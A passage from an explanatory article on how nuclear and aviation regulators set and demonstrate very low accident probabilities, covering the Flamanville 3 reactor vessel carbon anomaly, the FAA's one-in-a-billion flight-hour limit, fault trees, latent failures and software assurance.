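A calculated frequency includes only the failures that analysts put into the model, and for some of the physics of a melting core they lack the experimental data to say how uncertain the result is. Modro and colleagues think that quantifying every uncertainty in how a severe accident develops is impractical, and recommend identifying the most important ones and studying them separately. The IAEA suggests changing the assumptions one at a time to see whether the conclusion survives. If a slightly earlier vessel failure would mean that the valves opened too late, the conclusion does not survive, even if the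 calculated frequency is very low.

If a designer uses a frequency target for large or early releases, the frequencies of all the sequences that lead to such a release must add up to less than the target. If the limit applied to each sequence separately, a designer could meet it by splitting the risk into more sequences. For example, a pipe break with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ would fail a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per sequence. But an analyst could describe it as ten breaks in ten sections of pipe, each with a frequency of 10⁻⁷, and all ten would pass even though their total frequency is still 10⁻⁶.

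The mix of methods varies by case. To rule out leaks that bypass the containment, analysts review every pipe, cable and hatch that passes through its wall. They can then use the failure rates of valves, power supplies and signals to estimate how often the isolation valves would fail. Failure rates are less helpful for judging whether a core catcher would stop the molten core from going through the floor, because that depends mainly on heat transfer.

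### The reactor vessel

A rupture of the reactor vessel does not fit this pattern, because safety systems cannot deal with it. The core would lose its cooling water almost at once, and the pressure wave or flying debris could break the containment at the same time. The whole case therefore depends on the first level of defence in depth, which here means making a vessel that will not break.

According to the IAEA, showing that a reactor vessel is extremely unlikely to fail requires the manufacturer to choose suitable steel, make the vessel as free of defects as possible, and show that it could tolerate those that remain. Engineers must also understand how defects grow. During operation, the plant's staff must limit the stresses that age the metal, watch continuously for leaks, and inspect the vessel throughout its life. Some countries treat this as a separate concept, called "break preclusion"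 or "incredibility of failure". The case for other large components, such as the pressuriser, can be a little easier because the designer can instead show that the containment would survive their failure.

Operating experience alone cannot prove that a vessel's rupture rate is low enough. If a fleet has run for T vessel-years without a rupture, the highest rate consistent with that record at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/T, because e⁻³ is roughly 0.05. A clean record of 20,000 vessel-years would show only that the rate is below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per vessel-year. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million vessel-years without a rupture. Engineers can supplement the record with probabilistic fracture mechanics, which estimates the chance of a break from measurements of toughness, stress and defects, but the accuracy of that estimate is limited by the quality of the information about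 the steel.

### Excess carbon at Flamanville 3

Flamanville 3, an EPR in Normandy, tested this approach. The reactor vessel has a domed bottom, the lower head, and a removable domed lid, the closure head. At the end of 2014, EDF, the plant's owner, found that the steel in the middle of both domes contained too much carbon. According to IRSN's *Note on the assessment of the serviceability of the closure head* (2017), carbon reached 0.32 per cent in places, against an expected maximum of 0.22 per cent.

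Carbon does not spread evenly through a large steel ingot as it cools. Metallurgists knew of this effect, and the industry had techniques to avoid it. Forges normally cut away the part with too much carbon, but Creusot Forge, a plant owned by the manufacturer Areva NP, had not removed enough of it. The domes for the EPR needed a heavier ingot than those for earlier reactors, and Areva had underestimated the problem.

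Extra carbon makes steel less tough, or less able to stop a crack from spreading. ASN's *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor pressure vessel anomaly* (2017), a notice from what was then the French nuclear regulator, explains that a crack in one of the domes could spread and break the vessel, and the fuel would lose its cooling. According to the notice, the safety case had to demonstrate "that it is impossible for the vessel to fracture".

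A vessel can break suddenly if it has a harmful crack, its steel is not tough enough and it comes under a heavy load, all at the same time. The heaviest loads are mostly thermal shocks, such as cold water hitting hot steel during an accident. Areva therefore tried to show that the steel was tough enough to withstand the worst crack and the worst load together.

Cutting up the Flamanville domes to test them would have destroyed them, so Areva cut up three full-size domes made in the same way, which had been intended for EPRs in Britain and the United States. The carbon had raised, by some tens of degrees, the temperature below which the steel becomes brittle. Inspectors found no cracks in the Flamanville domes, but their instruments could not detect cracks below a certain size, so Areva assumed that each dome contained a crack of the smallest detectable size.

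ASN gives the formula that Areva used to compare toughness with load:

reserve factor = toughness / (safety factor × stress)

A reserve factor of 1.2 means the steel could withstand 20 per cent more than the calculated stress multiplied by the safety factor. The reserve factors were above 1 in every case, though well below what they would have been without the extra carbon. IRSN repeated part of the analysis with its own calculations, and laboratories outside the Areva group did most of the testing.

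This was strong evidence that the vessel would hold, but IRSN pointed out that a calculation could not restore all the guarantees that good manufacturing should have provided. The first level of defence, which matters most for a vessel, was weaker than planned. IRSN wanted extra inspections to check that no cracks appeared during operation. These seemed feasible for the lower head but more difficult for the closure head, because many tubes pass through it. IRSN advised replacing the closure head within a few years if nobody could find a way to inspect it.

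Most members of ASN's expert committee on pressure equipment (GP ESPN) found the steel tough enough and supported the extra inspections, according to its *Opinion on the consequences of the carbon concentration anomaly* (2017). Two members, Marignac and Autret, disagreed. They accepted that Areva had followed the expected method, but argued that inspections only detect cracks and do not restore the lost margin. They also objected that the companies had kept installing the vessel before finding out how bad the steel was. They thought both domes could still be replaced and that an exemption would set a lasting precedent.

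In its formal opinion that October, ASN (2017) found that Areva had not met the legal requirement to qualify its manufacturing process, but that the vessel could go into service on certain conditions. EDF would have to inspect the lower head for cracks at every full requalification of the cooling circuit, and could not use the closure head after 31 December 2024. EDF still hoped to keep the closure head by showing that regular checks would be enough, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF 'aims to prove' Flamanville 3 reactor cap can stay*.

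Construction delays shortened the time the head could be used before the deadline. When ASN authorised the vessel in 2018, it expected the reactor to start in autumn 2019, so the head would have been in use for about five years. By 2023, EDF was planning to start the reactor in early 2024. ASN (2023) agreed to let the head stay until the first refuelling outage, which EDF expected 15 to 18 months after commissioning. The head would still be in use for less time than ASN had accepted in 2018, and EDF would not need a separate shutdown to replace it.

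The reactor first achieved a chain reaction in September 2024. The new head reached the site in June 2026, according to *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid* (2026) by Laponche and Labrousse, two critics of the project. Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026) reported that EDF was due to shut the reactor down on 26 September 2026 for nearly a year of work, including replacing the head.

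ASN's decision is easier to defend for the closure head than for the lower head because the closure head's use was limited to five years, one-twelfth of the reactor's intended 60-year life. A time limit reduces the total risk even if the risk per year stays the same. But the lack of equivalent inspections of the closure head during those years weakens the case. ASN accepted this because nobody had identified a mechanism that could create a crack or make one grow quickly. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on what engineers know about the steel.

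The lower head is meant to stay in place for the life of the plant, so one would expect the regulator, ASN, to ask whether replacing it was reasonably practicable. Marignac and Autret thought replacement was technically possible. IRSN left the question for ASN to consider, but ASN's published opinion does not discuss it.

A great deal of money depended on ASN's ruling. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1021* (2017) had made French state aid to the Areva group conditional on either ASN not finding the parts unfit because of the carbon or a decision by EDF. The outside tests and IRSN's calculations are evidence that the technical case was sound, and the aid condition doesn't show that money influenced the ruling. But by the time ASN had to decide, the vessel was already in place, and rejecting it would have been far more expensive than rejecting an ingot.

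The case also shows how fragile the evidence for a vessel can be. Laponche and Labrousse write that ASN had warned EDF about serious quality problems at Creusot Forge as early as 2005. In 2016, irregularities came to light at the plant, and ASN made Areva repeat some of the original tests on the domes. The new results agreed with the old ones, but a safety case based on manufacturing quality also needs trustworthy manufacturing records, and ASN could no longer assume that the plant's records were reliable.

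### Does "impossible" depend on the model?

ASN asked for proof that the vessel could not fracture, but accepted calculated margins, inspections and a deadline. A sceptic could object that every claim of impossibility also falls short of proof. The laws of nature have no exceptions, but applying them to a particular reactor requires a description of it, and that description may be wrong.

All three examples of physical impossibility have this weakness. The strength of the feedback in a core depends on the fuel and the amount of boron in the water, both of which change during operation. The argument about unborated water assumes that engineers have found every place where such water could collect. The pressure tubes protect the plant only if they fail before the fuel melts.

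The IAEA's guide gives an example of an argument that stops working when the plant changes. In some reactors the control rods can melt before the fuel does. If the operators then flood the damaged core with unborated water to cool it, the chain reaction could restart. An analysis of an intact core would not cover this accident. The guide treats it as an accident to make extremely unlikely, not as a physically impossible one.

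A small chance that an impossibility argument is wrong can account for most of the estimated accident frequency. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that the accident would have a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year if the argument were mistaken. The expected frequency is then 10⁻⁷ per year, although the argument gives zero. Both inputs are invented, and in practice nobody knows how to measure the chance of a serious mistake.

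Defenders of the method point out that the IAEA requires designers to validate their computer codes, support their claims with credible research, and identify the limits of their models. These steps help with known uncertainties, but validation cannot reveal a pipe that was left out of the model.

Some assumptions are much easier to check than others. An inspector can measure a tank, but it is much harder to establish that a tired operator will open the right valve 99 times out of 100. The IAEA's preference for showing that a release is physically impossible makes sense, even if the proof is never absolute, because it excludes operators and active components and so removes many of the assumptions most likely to fail.

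Designers can also respond to a doubtful model by changing the plant. At Loviisa, a failure of the air cooling in the instrument rooms could have set off a complicated sequence of events that was hard to analyse and might have led to a large release. In 1990 Fortum installed a second, redundant cooling system rather than trying to settle the question with a better calculation. Niemelä and colleagues write that this is still the single change that has most reduced the plant's core damage frequency.

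Later studies at Loviisa found that even a very small leak of hot coolant could be dangerous in a room full of measuring equipment, because the heat could leave the operators without information about the reactor. Fortum moved some pipes out of the room and fitted devices to limit the flow from others. The engineers were using the risk model to look for problems, and might have missed this one if they had used it only to check whether the plant met its target.

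The last reply is that nobody has to rely on the proof alone. Modro and colleagues saw no justification for dropping emergency planning while the ability to demonstrate practical elimination was so limited, and the IAEA still requires such planning. This reply is strong for most accidents, because several other layers of protection would also have to fail. It is much weaker if the reactor vessel breaks, because the emergency plan might be the only layer left and there might be too little time to carry it out.

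## Where does one in a billion flight hours come from?

The figure comes from work on Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. British regulators took the chance of a severe accident to be about one in a million per flight hour, and estimated that the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of such accidents. They concluded that systems should cause less than one severe accident in ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an airliner had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of that total. The FAA describes the calculation in an appendix to its 2024 guidance:

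10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A billion hours is about 114,000 years.

### Why regulators wanted a number

Regulators once controlled aircraft systems by telling designers what to build. One early code required guards on chain sprockets to keep the chain from jamming. This worked while most systems were simple and self-contained, according to *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021). The automatic landing systems of the early 1960s had far more connections and dependencies, and such detailed rules became too constraining. Regulators began to specify a level of safety instead, and left designers to show by analysis and testing that they had met it. Concorde's complicated systems sped up the change.

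The Concorde standard set no numerical limit for individual catastrophic failure conditions. Regulators relied on the principle that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, and required the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions to stay below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The FAA reports that checking this total proved onerous and somewhat impractical, because engineers had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results. Giving each condition a fixed share of the total, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, let them check one condition at a time. Britain wrote this limit into its general airworthiness requirements.

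*CS-25 Amendment 24*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2020 revision of its standards for large aeroplanes, gives the same derivation and acknowledges that regulators "arbitrarily" assumed one hundred catastrophic conditions. If an aircraft had 300, each exactly at the limit, the total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, three times what the British regulators intended.

The starting accident rate is also uncertain. Vincent puts it at roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and presents the target for systems as an improvement on past performance. In the American and European accounts, the target only requires new aircraft to be no worse than old ones. The rates may differ because Vincent includes accidents from all causes, while EASA includes only serious accidents with operational or airframe-related causes. Starting from four per million and requiring no improvement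 would have produced a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is a small difference because regulators treat the limit as an order of magnitude.

### From Concorde to the current guidance

American regulators described very rare failures in words long before they used numbers. US rules used the phrase "extremely remote" in 1945, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which introduced the current regulation. "Extremely improbable" later replaced it. In 1970 the FAA began to require manufacturers to consider combinations of failures as well as single ones.

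The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) introduced the numbers, largely following the British scheme. It sorted aircraft functions into non-essential, essential and critical. Failures of critical functions had to be extremely improbable, with a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less. The FAA described such events as so unlikely that engineers "need not" consider them ever to occur, unless engineering judgment suggested otherwise.

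In 1988 the FAA replaced that guidance and began to classify failure conditions instead of functions. The classes were minor, major and catastrophic. European regulators used almost the same text but kept a fourth class from the British scheme, "hazardous", between major and catastrophic. The FAA had no such class, but asked that more severe major conditions be less likely than milder ones.

Neither American document explained the calculation in much detail. *Normalized Average Probability*, an article on the anonymous mathematics website MathPages, attributes years of differing interpretations to their brevity. An advisory committee of regulators and manufacturers later wrote fuller guidance. EASA adopted the committee's recommendations in 2003, but the FAA did not complete its revision until 2024. That revision added the hazardous class and put the verbal definitions into the regulation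 itself, leaving the numbers in guidance.

Since the 2024 revision, "extremely remote" has described failure conditions up to a hundred times more likely than "extremely improbable" ones, but the FAA notes that two older rules still use "extremely remote" in its original, stricter sense.

### The ladder from minor to catastrophic

Failure conditions with worse effects must be less likely, so the limit for catastrophic ones is the strictest. The FAA's current guidance uses these classes.

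| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Some discomfort; slightly more work for the pilots | Probable | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins | Distress or injuries; significantly more work for the pilots | Remote | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ |
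| Hazardous | Much smaller margins | Serious or fatal injury to a few people; pilots too burdened to be relied on | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ |
| Catastrophic | Usually loss of the aircraft | Multiple deaths | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The upper end of each band is the limit, and any lower probability is acceptable. Manufacturers do not have to calculate anything for minor conditions, because the FAA accepts that ordinary industry practice meets the standard.

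The likelihood terms are also defined in words. A probable failure condition is expected to happen at least once in the life of each aircraft. A remote one may happen several times across a number of aircraft of the type, and an extremely remote one may happen a few times across all of them. An extremely improbable one is not expected to happen during the operational life of the type.

### What the number measures

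The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is likely to occur in the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. Engineers normally calculate it from a typical flight:

average probability per flight hour = probability on an average flight ÷ average flight length in hours

Dividing by the average flight length can make a system that is dangerous only for part of a flight look safer than it is. MathPages gives an example of a failure that can happen only in the first half hour, with a probability of 10⁻⁸ on each flight. If the average flight lasts ten hours, the probability is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which just meets the limit. If the average flight lasts two hours, it is 5 × 10⁻⁹, which exceeds the limit. The difference makes some sense, because an aircraft on the shorter flights takes off five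 times as often in the same number of hours, but a passenger faces the same danger at take-off on either aircraft.

Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, if a failure condition matters only in one phase of flight, the manufacturer divides its probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts. This stops long flights from lowering the calculated risk. The system in the example would then have a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour on both aircraft, ten times the limit.

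An average can also hide a few unusually dangerous flights, such as those that begin with a latent failure. In 2024 the FAA addressed some of these by adding separate limits for catastrophes that take only two failures, one of which could go undetected for more than one flight.

The words "on the order of" in the guidance allow some tolerance. Engineers rarely know the failure rates of parts precisely, so a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not meaningfully different from 2 × 10⁻⁹. In 1982 the FAA allowed for this by treating its probability ranges as overlapping. It now says that a factor of three can count as "on the order of" for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, and a factor of two for major ones. A catastrophic condition calculated at 3 × 10⁻⁹ can therefore pass, and the FAA may accept a larger factor case by case. It also tells manufacturers to allow for uncertainty conservatively,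 which makes the limit harder to meet.

### A large fleet at the limit

Suppose a manufacturer builds 5,000 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet would fly 450 million hours. If a catastrophic failure condition were exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the expected number of occurrences would be 450,000,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.45. The chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.45), or about 36 per cent.

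| Case | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One condition at 10⁻⁹ | 0.45 | 36% |
| One condition at 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.35 | 74% |
| One condition at 10⁻⁹, with 500 aircraft instead of 5,000 | 0.045 | 4% |
| A hundred conditions, each at 10⁻⁹ | 45 | Almost certain |

Calling an event with a 36 per cent chance "not anticipated to occur" is a stretch, though the description is reasonable for a fleet of 500 aircraft. The verbal definition gets stricter as the fleet grows, because more flying gives a failure more opportunities to happen, but the numerical limit stays the same. For 95 per cent confidence that a particular failure condition would never occur in the larger fleet, its probability would have to be about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, roughly a ninth of the limit.

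The FAA's stated aim is even stricter, which is that an extremely improbable condition should not be expected to occur on any large aeroplane covered by the standard, whoever built it. In practice, the FAA judges each application separately, so manufacturers only have to show this for their own type. If ten types had fleets as large as the one in the example, and each had an equivalent failure condition at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes from that kind of failure across all ten would be 4.5.

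A hundred conditions at the limit would produce 45 catastrophes in 30 years, or three every two years, from one type of aircraft. This would not breach the rule, because the definition applies to each condition separately. It would also match the total rate set by the British regulators, since 10⁻⁷ per hour over 450 million hours gives 45. That rate allows many accidents in a fleet that flies ten million hours every eight months, though it looked low when they set it.

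The figure of 45 catastrophes is the maximum if every calculation is correct and a hundred failure conditions each have a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A real aircraft could have fewer such conditions or keep many of them well below the limit, so the figure is not a forecast. How often these failures actually happen is a separate empirical question.

### Why the FAA does not call it a target

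The FAA says that its probability figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations", although regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from an accident rate. British regulators started with a limit for the whole aircraft and divided it among failure conditions. The FAA applies the resulting share to each condition without requiring anyone to add up the shares.

This leaves more room than the IAEA's method does for splitting one risk into several, but only to a limited extent, because manufacturers define a failure condition by its effect and the calculation must include every combination of failures and events that contributes to it. If ten combinations could each disable all the flight controls, their probabilities count towards one limit. But total loss of flight control and an uncontrollable fire would be two conditions, each with its own limit of 10⁻⁹.

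According to the FAA, a manufacturer that meets the one-in-a-billion figure still fails the requirement if relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. The figure applies only to hazards that engineers can sensibly treat as statistical, and it supplements engineering judgment and the ban on catastrophic single failures.

The FAA also no longer uses the derivation to justify the figure. It says it has kept the Concorde values because the combination of methods has continued to give acceptable safety in service. This is a better argument than the assumed hundred conditions, but it supports the whole package of design rules and reviews and does not show that 10⁻⁹ is a better limit than 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹⁰. The argument is also weaker for new kinds of aircraft, which have no such record. Vincent reported in 2021 that EASA planned to apply the same figure to electric aircraft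 that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities.

### What the limit leaves out

The limit does not cover some dangers, such as failures of escape slides and emergency lighting, because nobody can calculate a useful probability for them. Too many different things can lead to an evacuation for the FAA to define suitable scenarios, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. For similar reasons, it does not ask for the probability of certain single brake failures. A separate rule requires that such a failure at most double the aircraft's braking distance.

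Other dangers may be too common to meet the limit. EASA estimates from service experience that a flight control surface jams between once in a million and once in ten million flight hours, which is 100 to 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. Regulators therefore assume that a jam will happen and require the aircraft to be able to land safely anyway. EASA also wants there to be no more than a one in 1,000 chance that further failures would then prevent a safe landing. If jams occur once in a million flight hours, the combined probability is at most one in a billion per flight hour.

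Separate rules also cover debris from a propeller or a burst engine rotor. An aircraft's natural behaviour in a stall is outside the limit too, but the stall warning system is within it.

The largest omission is probably human error. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of mistakes by pilots or maintenance workers. The analysis can assume that pilots respond correctly to a failure if they would recognise it and the necessary response would not overload them. The IAEA, by contrast, expects nuclear safety calculations to include the chance that operators fail to open a valve.

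The assumption that pilots will respond correctly can make a large difference. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and the right response from the pilots keeps its effects no worse than major. The failure then meets the limit for a major condition. If pilots got the response wrong one time in 100 and the aircraft crashed, the failure would cause a catastrophe once in ten million hours, 100 times as often as the limit for catastrophic conditions allows. As a safeguard, the FAA has pilots and human factors specialists review the assumed response, with simulator or flight tests where necessary. If they find that crews could not cope, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

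Software errors are also missing from the calculation. In 1988 the FAA explained that nobody could feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors left in a program after testing. Manufacturers instead follow a controlled development process that is more rigorous when a malfunction would be more serious.

The severity scale has no class above catastrophic, so a failure that would kill two people has the same probability limit as one that would kill 400. A failure that would kill one person can be classed as hazardous, where the permitted probability is 100 times higher. When the FAA was revising the rule, Canada's regulator argued that any death should count as catastrophic. The FAA refused because the change would have departed from long-standing practice and from the European definition.

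## How does a manufacturer show that a failure is extremely improbable?

The manufacturer first decides how serious each failure would be, then traces what could cause it and estimates how often those causes would occur together. This estimate is only part of the case, because the FAA rejects some designs however low their calculated probability of failure, and for software it accepts evidence of careful development instead of a failure rate.

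### From functions to causes

The manufacturer starts early in the design with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems have to do, such as steering, braking or showing the pilots their airspeed. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped or operated wrongly, and assign the resulting failure condition a class from minor to catastrophic. The class determines the permitted probability, the depth of the later analysis and the rigour of the development process, so a mistake at this stage affects the later work.

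Failures in different systems can be worse in combination, so the FAA expects manufacturers to assess the whole aircraft as well as each system, especially where systems share sensors or computers. For example, a crew could probably cope with losing either the anti-skid control on the wheel brakes or the wing panels that help slow the aircraft after landing, but losing both on a short, wet runway might be much worse.

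For each serious failure condition, engineers usually draw a fault tree. They put the condition at the top and the events that could cause it underneath, joined by logic gates. If several things must all fail, they use an "and" gate and multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent. If any one failure is enough, they use an "or" gate and add the probabilities, which is accurate when these are small. They continue down the tree until they reach parts with known failure rates.

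A minimal cut set is a smallest group of failures that is enough to cause the condition at the top. To a good approximation:

probability of the failure condition = sum, over all minimal cut sets, of the product of the probabilities in each set

If a cut set for a catastrophic condition has only one member, the design is unacceptable, and engineers can tell this before they enter any probabilities in the fault tree.

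Like a nuclear risk model, a fault tree includes only the causes that someone thought of, so engineers also start from the individual parts and trace the effects of each failure. The FAA acknowledges that nobody can do this exhaustively for modern microcircuits, so engineers often analyse functions instead of components and make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions. Such studies tend to find the most common ways for a part to fail, but the FAA warns that an obscure failure can matter more, such as an intermittent short circuit that hides a fault from the device monitoring it.

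### The ban on catastrophic single failures

Engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and no such failure may be catastrophic. Even with excellent evidence that a bolt breaks only once in a trillion hours, a manufacturer would have to redesign the aircraft if its breaking would be catastrophic.

This may seem wasteful, since one failure in a trillion hours is a thousand times rarer than the limit of one in a billion. Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator made a similar argument when the FAA was writing its 2024 rule on how system failures affect an aircraft's structure. They wanted to leave out single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing wanted to keep them in, and the FAA did, on the grounds that leaving them out would reduce safety.

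The best argument for the ban is that frequent failures are easier to measure than rare ones. If a catastrophe requires two independent failures, each with a rate of one in 100,000 hours, engineers can check both rates in service. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would produce about a dozen failures of each part every month. If a single failure can cause the catastrophe, engineers have to establish a rate of one in a billion hours directly, and the same fleet would take about 67 years, on average, to produce one such failure.

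The ban has a narrow exception. Engineers can disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would "unequivocally conclude" that it would not occur, or would occur only as part of an unrelated event that was already catastrophic. The FAA does not allow probabilistic methods for this judgment. If it did, manufacturers could avoid the ban by calculating a low enough probability of failure. The exception is close to the nuclear idea of physical impossibility, but it relies on agreement among experts, who may all have overlooked the same thing.

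The FAA is a little more flexible when a single failure is dangerous only in rare circumstances, such as the failure of a fire extinguishing system, which matters only if there is a fire. Its accepted figure for a fire in a cargo compartment is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, so an extinguishing system that failed one time in 35 would bring the combined probability down to one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA also says that any single failure that disables such a system should meet the standard for a major failure condition, so the equipment has to be reasonably reliable even though fires are rare.

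### When two channels share a cause

Because of the ban, manufacturers duplicate critical systems. Suppose that an aircraft has two channels, each with its own sensor, computer and motor, and that either can control the aircraft alone. On a one-hour flight, each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion, which is ten times better than the limit.

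Now suppose that 1 per cent of channel failures come from something that disables both channels, such as a leak that soaks both computers. The chance of losing both becomes

(0.01 × 10⁻⁵) + (0.99 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 10⁻⁷

or about one in ten million, a hundred times over the limit. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the shared cause. A third channel would not help if the same leak could reach it.

The failure probability would return to one in a billion only if fewer than about 0.009 per cent of channel failures, or one in 11,000, had a shared cause. Engineers would need more than a billion channel-hours of service to see 11,000 failures, so they cannot measure such a small fraction before certification. They have to look for shared causes and remove them.

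The FAA describes three studies for this. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers search each area of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, or that a mechanic could easily install wrongly. In a particular risk analysis, they trace the damage from an outside threat, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, through every system it could reach. In a common mode analysis, they check whether the failures combined in a fault tree are independent, including whether one mistake in design, manufacture or maintenance could cause them all.

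If the manufacturer cannot show that two failures are independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure. The leak in the example would therefore break the ban on catastrophic single failures as well as the numerical limit. This rule rightly puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but justifying the multiplication of 10⁻⁵ by 10⁻⁵ is difficult and relies mostly on engineering judgment.

### Failures that stay hidden

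A backup may have stopped working long before anyone needs it. Suppose the second channel is a standby that gives no warning when it fails. Each channel still fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, but mechanics discover a failed standby only when they check it. If they check every T hours, the average fraction of flights made with a failed standby is about 10⁻⁵ × T/2.

| Interval between checks | Average chance that the standby is already dead | Chance of losing both channels, per flight hour |
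| --- | --- | --- |
| Every one-hour flight | Close to zero | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 200 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Never, over 60,000 hours | 1 in 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The hardware is identical in every row. The aircraft just meets the limit with a check every 20 hours, but with a check every 1,000 hours its failure probability is 50 times the limit.

The FAA cites the 1991 crash of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as an example of this danger. The aircraft took off with undetected contamination in a valve controlling a thrust reverser, a device that helps slow an aircraft on the runway. A short circuit then occurred, the reverser opened in flight, and all 223 people on board died.

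US regulation did not set specific limits on such combinations until 2024. The manufacturer must now eliminate every significant latent failure as far as practical, for instance by adding a monitor that alerts the crew. Where that is not practical, it must minimise how long the failure can stay hidden. It must also include any inspections needed to control the risk in the aircraft's mandatory maintenance limits. This was already industry practice for most manufacturers.

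The rule is stricter if two failures together can cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding further protection is impractical. Once a hidden failure has occurred, the remaining chance of catastrophe must be "remote", meaning at most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. For each failure that could then trigger the catastrophe, the hidden failures it could combine with must have a total probability of no more than one in 1,000.

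These limits are needed because a design can meet the general limit on average and still be much more dangerous on some flights. Suppose a hidden failure is present on one flight in a million, and a second failure, with a rate of one in 1,000 per hour, would then destroy the aircraft. The average probability of catastrophe is one in a billion per hour, which meets the general limit. But a crew that took off with the hidden failure would face a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every hour. The new rule excludes that design. The general limit still applies, because a design at both of the new limits would have a combined probability of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸, ten times the general limit.

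The FAA originally proposed the one in 1,000 limit for all significant latent failures. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would apply even where it would take four or five failures to cause a disaster, and the FAA moved the wider limit into guidance. This was a reasonable concession, since several other protections would still be working. More frequent inspection can also do harm. The FAA accepts longer intervals between inspections that are complicated or invasive, because mechanics working beside the runway are more likely to make a mistake than those in a workshop.

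### Why software gets no failure rate

Software does not wear out, and a program given the same inputs and internal state will do the same thing every time. It fails only when a flight produces a situation that the programmers or designers handled wrongly. Two identical computers protect an aircraft against a broken chip but not against a bug, because both copies of the software contain the same error and would make the same mistake at the same moment.

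In principle, software still has a failure rate, defined by how often real flights produce a situation that triggers an error, but this rate is hard to measure. According to the FAA, engineers may be unable to identify every possible state of a complex system, or there may be too many states to test. Manufacturers instead follow a controlled development process that covers errors in the requirements, design and code, which the FAA calls development assurance. The main standard for software is DO-178, from the US standards body RTCA. Its current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and has five levels.

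| Level | Worst effect of a malfunction | Number of objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition must be shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

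For example, a program might allow an action if the aircraft is on the ground and either of two switches is on. At level B, the tests need one case where the program allows the action and one where it doesn't. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four of the eight possible cases. Someone other than the author must also verify 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, compared with 18 of 69 at level B.

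None of these levels corresponds to a measured failure rate. They give good reason to expect fewer coding errors, but they protect much less against a design that is wrong in some unusual situation. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 off Western Australia pitched sharply down twice without a command from the pilots, and more than 100 people were hurt. A faulty unit was sending false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The flight control software compared three sources, but one pattern of spikes could get past this check. Australia's accident investigators knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, so no realistic test programme would have lasted long enough to find the flaw by chance.

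### What testing can show

The statistics that limit what a clean record can show about reactor vessels also apply to aircraft software. After T hours without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/T. To show a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, they therefore need:

T ≈ 3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ hours

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years, and the fleet of 5,000 airliners would need 200 years. If one failure occurred during the test, the test would have to run for about 4.7 billion hours in total. Strictly speaking, engineers would also have to restart the test whenever they changed the software.

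Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined possible ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and extrapolate the curve, but they found this still took far too much testing. Another was to have separate teams each write a version of the program, then use the output that most versions agree on. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two versions would rarely fail together.

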